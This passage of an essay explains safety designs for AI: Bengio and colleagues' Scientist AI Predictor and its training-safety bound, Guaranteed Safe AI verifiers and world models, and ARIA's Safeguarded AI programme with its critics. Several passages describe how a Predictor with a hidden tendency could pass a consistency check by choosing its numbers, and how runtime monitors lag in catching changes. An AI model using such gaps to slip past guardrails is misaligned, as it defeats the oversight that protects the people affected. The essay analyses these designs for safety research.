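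Bengio and colleagues' main assurance is that the gap shrinks as computing power grows. Their training objective has a single best solution, the correct probability for every question. The world model can generate as many practice cases as computing power allows, so data does not limit how closely the network can approach that solution. They believe current language models, by contrast, become more prone to deception with more training.

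The promise applies to the limit of unlimited computing power and doesn't give the size of the error for a particular network on a particular question. Bengio and colleagues discuss two kinds of error that remain in practice. One is that the system may get the details of a good theory slightly wrong. For this, they suggest estimating the error and setting a more cautious threshold. If the network's 5% estimate had a margin of error of 6 percentage points, for example, the guardrail would treat it as 11% and block the plan.

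The other error is to miss a good theory. The search has been compared to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, where reaching one peak doesn't show that there isn't a higher one elsewhere. Giving the system every existing scientific theory as a candidate would help, but there could still be a better theory that nobody has thought of.

The network can also affect the weights. Weighing a theory requires the likelihood of the data, and for a large theory this can be as hard to compute as any other answer, so the inference machine may have to estimate it. Bengio and colleagues expect this to favour theories that take less computation to use, such as chemistry over quantum physics for large molecules. But the weights are then not an independent check on the network, because the network that returned 5% for the sensor might also have helped to set theory B's weight of 61.4%.

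In 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories about single domains.

### The 2026 version

The revised design relies on executable theories even less. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a network called the Predictor assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Programs appear in the mathematics, where a causal model is a program that specifies how other statements and chance determine whether each statement is true. The ideal answer is an average over all such programs, weighted by the data. To answer a question, the system uses the Predictor, which training has pushed towards the ideal answer, instead of running the programs.

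The training data also differ from a language model's. Before training, most sources are converted into records of who claimed what. "Compound C is safe" might become "Author A wrote in 2025 that compound C is safe", and the Predictor must separately estimate the probability that the compound is safe. The aim is for the system to report what is probably true instead of imitating what people write. Bengio and colleagues specify what this conversion must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

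The Predictor can answer directly. In the notation used earlier, this is y = f(x), and no part of it is faithful by construction.

It can also use a second network, the Explainer, which proposes statements that bear on the question. The Predictor gives these statements probabilities, and the system uses the probabilities to sample which statements are true. It then averages the Predictor's answers over the samples:

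Q(y|x) ≈ (1/K) × Σ Q(y|x, zₖ), with each zₖ drawn from Q(z|x)

Here x is the information in the question, y is the statement to predict, zₖ is the k-th sample, K is the number of samples, and Q is a probability from the Predictor. For the sensor, the Explainer might propose "Moisture gets into the sensor". If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.6, and gives failure a probability of 0.3 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, the average approaches

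0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 22%

The averaging is faithful by construction, but the network produces each number in it directly, with no more explanation than for ViperGPT's muffin count. A Predictor with a hidden tendency to answer 5% could still reach that answer by giving 0.1 for moisture, then 0.14 for failure with moisture and 0.04 without. The Explainer also receives the question before it chooses the statements, so the theory isn't fixed in advance.

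The two modes can at least be checked against each other. By the laws of probability, averaging over any statement should give the same result as the direct answer. If the direct answer is 5% and the average is 22%, at least one of the Predictor's numbers is wrong. The training objective penalizes such contradictions, whereas no rule of the system prevents an ordinary chain of thought from contradicting its answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor might still contain knowledge that it can't express as statements, and that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge.

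### A safety argument about training

Since the theories don't produce the answers, the argument for safety rests on how training selects the Predictor. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. Without such a reward, Bengio and colleagues argue, training has no reason to favour the rare Predictors that would steer people towards a harmful outcome. They sort all possible Predictors into groups with similar training error and prove that

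P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues note that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that R is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

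They present this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the figure is reassuring almost entirely because it does assume this. A single flaw that made the network rate a certain kind of flattery as harmless could cause all 10,000 errors. Researchers could test the claim by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute it, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

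The argument also assumes that the guardrail would be safe if the Predictor gave the ideal answers. Even the ideal answer may miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it, and Bengio and colleagues say their theorem does not cover harm from honest ignorance.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI uses a theory to check what an AI system does, so the theory doesn't have to produce the system's own answers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the term for a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then tries to establish that the system meets the specification, often in the form of a bound:

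P(harm | M, the AI's behaviour) ≤ ε

M is the world model and ε is the highest acceptable probability of harm.

For example, an AI system might recommend opening a dam's gate by 40%. The verifier uses M to work out how high the water could rise in any weather that M allows, and accepts the recommendation only if the level stays below the limit. The verdict is faithful by construction because it follows from this calculation. The recommendation doesn't have to be, so the system can remain a black box.

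The proof requires a world model, M, because safety depends on outcomes. Without M, a verifier could prove that the system never opens the gate by more than 50%, but not that the valley below stays dry. Proving that the valley stays dry requires rules that connect the gate, the river and the valley.

The rules also have to be in a form that software can reason about. A proof usually covers infinitely many cases, such as every possible amount of rain up to some maximum, so the verifier can't just run the model on examples and has to derive what holds in all cases. An English description doesn't determine the consequences precisely enough for this. A neural simulator does, but proving anything about every possible run of a large network is very hard.

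Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator ranks just above having no explicit world model. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, much as the Model Synthesis Architecture does for sports stories, and they expect accuracy to be one of the main challenges.

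The verifier can be easier to trust. Finding a proof may take a powerful AI system, but a few hundred lines of ordinary code can check one. Even an untrustworthy system can't make a correct checker accept an invalid proof.

Guaranteed safe AI therefore depends on executable theories much more than Scientist AI does. Faults in those theories also limit what it can guarantee. If M leaves out a crack in the dam, the proof is still valid, but it applies only to a dam without the crack.

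### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has been funding work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety.

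In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's work on developing specialized AI systems. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the abilities planned for those systems anyway.

Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, reports in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for writing and checking formal models. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The tools were fully funded by then, but some of the money for applications was still unallocated. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

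Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and other infrastructure that communicates over the internet. Software suits the approach because a program is already a formal object, so a model of it needs to leave out much less than a model of a city does. An American military research programme called HACMS had already used formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, in real systems such as a manned helicopter, where they withstood sustained attacks by testers.

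Ammann hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. For models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, Ammann suggests verification may have to establish consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so a proof of consistency would be much weaker than the guarantee in the original idea.

### Can a formal model be complete enough?

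Critics doubt that any formal model of the world will be complete enough to guarantee safety. Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, singling out a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and an essay by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Incomplete models have already caused failures. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

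They answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because the system's own model might be a neural network that no verifier can analyze. A proof of safety also has to cover every circumstance the model allows, while a plan has to work only in the circumstances that actually arise.

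One way to reduce the problem is to seek guarantees only in bounded domains. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that make DNA but provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. These would be useful, but such guarantees are much narrower than one for a general-purpose assistant. One commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI only for tasks they could formally verify.

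For less predictable surroundings, the model can include a set of possibilities, and the verifier must prove safety for each one. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for human behaviour. If a self-driving car's model allows a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, the car can plan to avoid every point the pedestrian could reach, without needing a theory of what the pedestrian is thinking.

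The maintenance strike shows how this caution weakens the guarantee. If the model allows any value from 1 to 2 for the strike's unknown multiplier m, the verifier can guarantee only that the chance of failure on a wet day is at most about 45%. If m could be as high as 4, the limit rises to about 77%, which is still correct but too high to be much help.

Conversation is even harder to model. The same commenter asked how anyone could produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model that includes every way a person might react. A model that included every possible reaction to a persuasive message would probably make it impossible to prove any message safe. Another comment on the post called it "risible" to claim that conservative models can be both sound and informative.

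Some of the disagreement is about what "guarantee" means. Agustín Martínez Suñé objected to a description of the approach as promising failure rates of 0%, and pointed out that a specification can itself set an acceptable probability of harm. The calculation can also allow for errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is then safe in the real world with probability of at least

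(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The formula is sound, but someone has to supply ε, and no proof within the model can establish how often the model is wrong.

Monitoring can catch some of these errors during use. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that checks whether the assumptions in its world model still hold. If they don't, it switches to a backup system that makes weaker assumptions and aims only for basic safety. Ammann's plan for the ARIA programme includes similar checks.

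The commenter who used the word "risible" also called monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, but a proof about a model applies to the world only while the model fits it, so it makes sense to keep checking the fit.

But a monitor needs time to detect a change. Suppose it raises an alarm when the sensor fails on at least three days out of five. If the sensor normally fails on 10% of days, the monitor would raise a false alarm in about 0.9% of five-day periods. If the strike raises the failure rate to 50%, the monitor has a 50% chance of detecting the change within the first five days, and the sensor will have failed at least three times by then. The backup also has to be able to prevent the harm, which it may do by slowing and stopping a car, but not once someone has already read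 a message.
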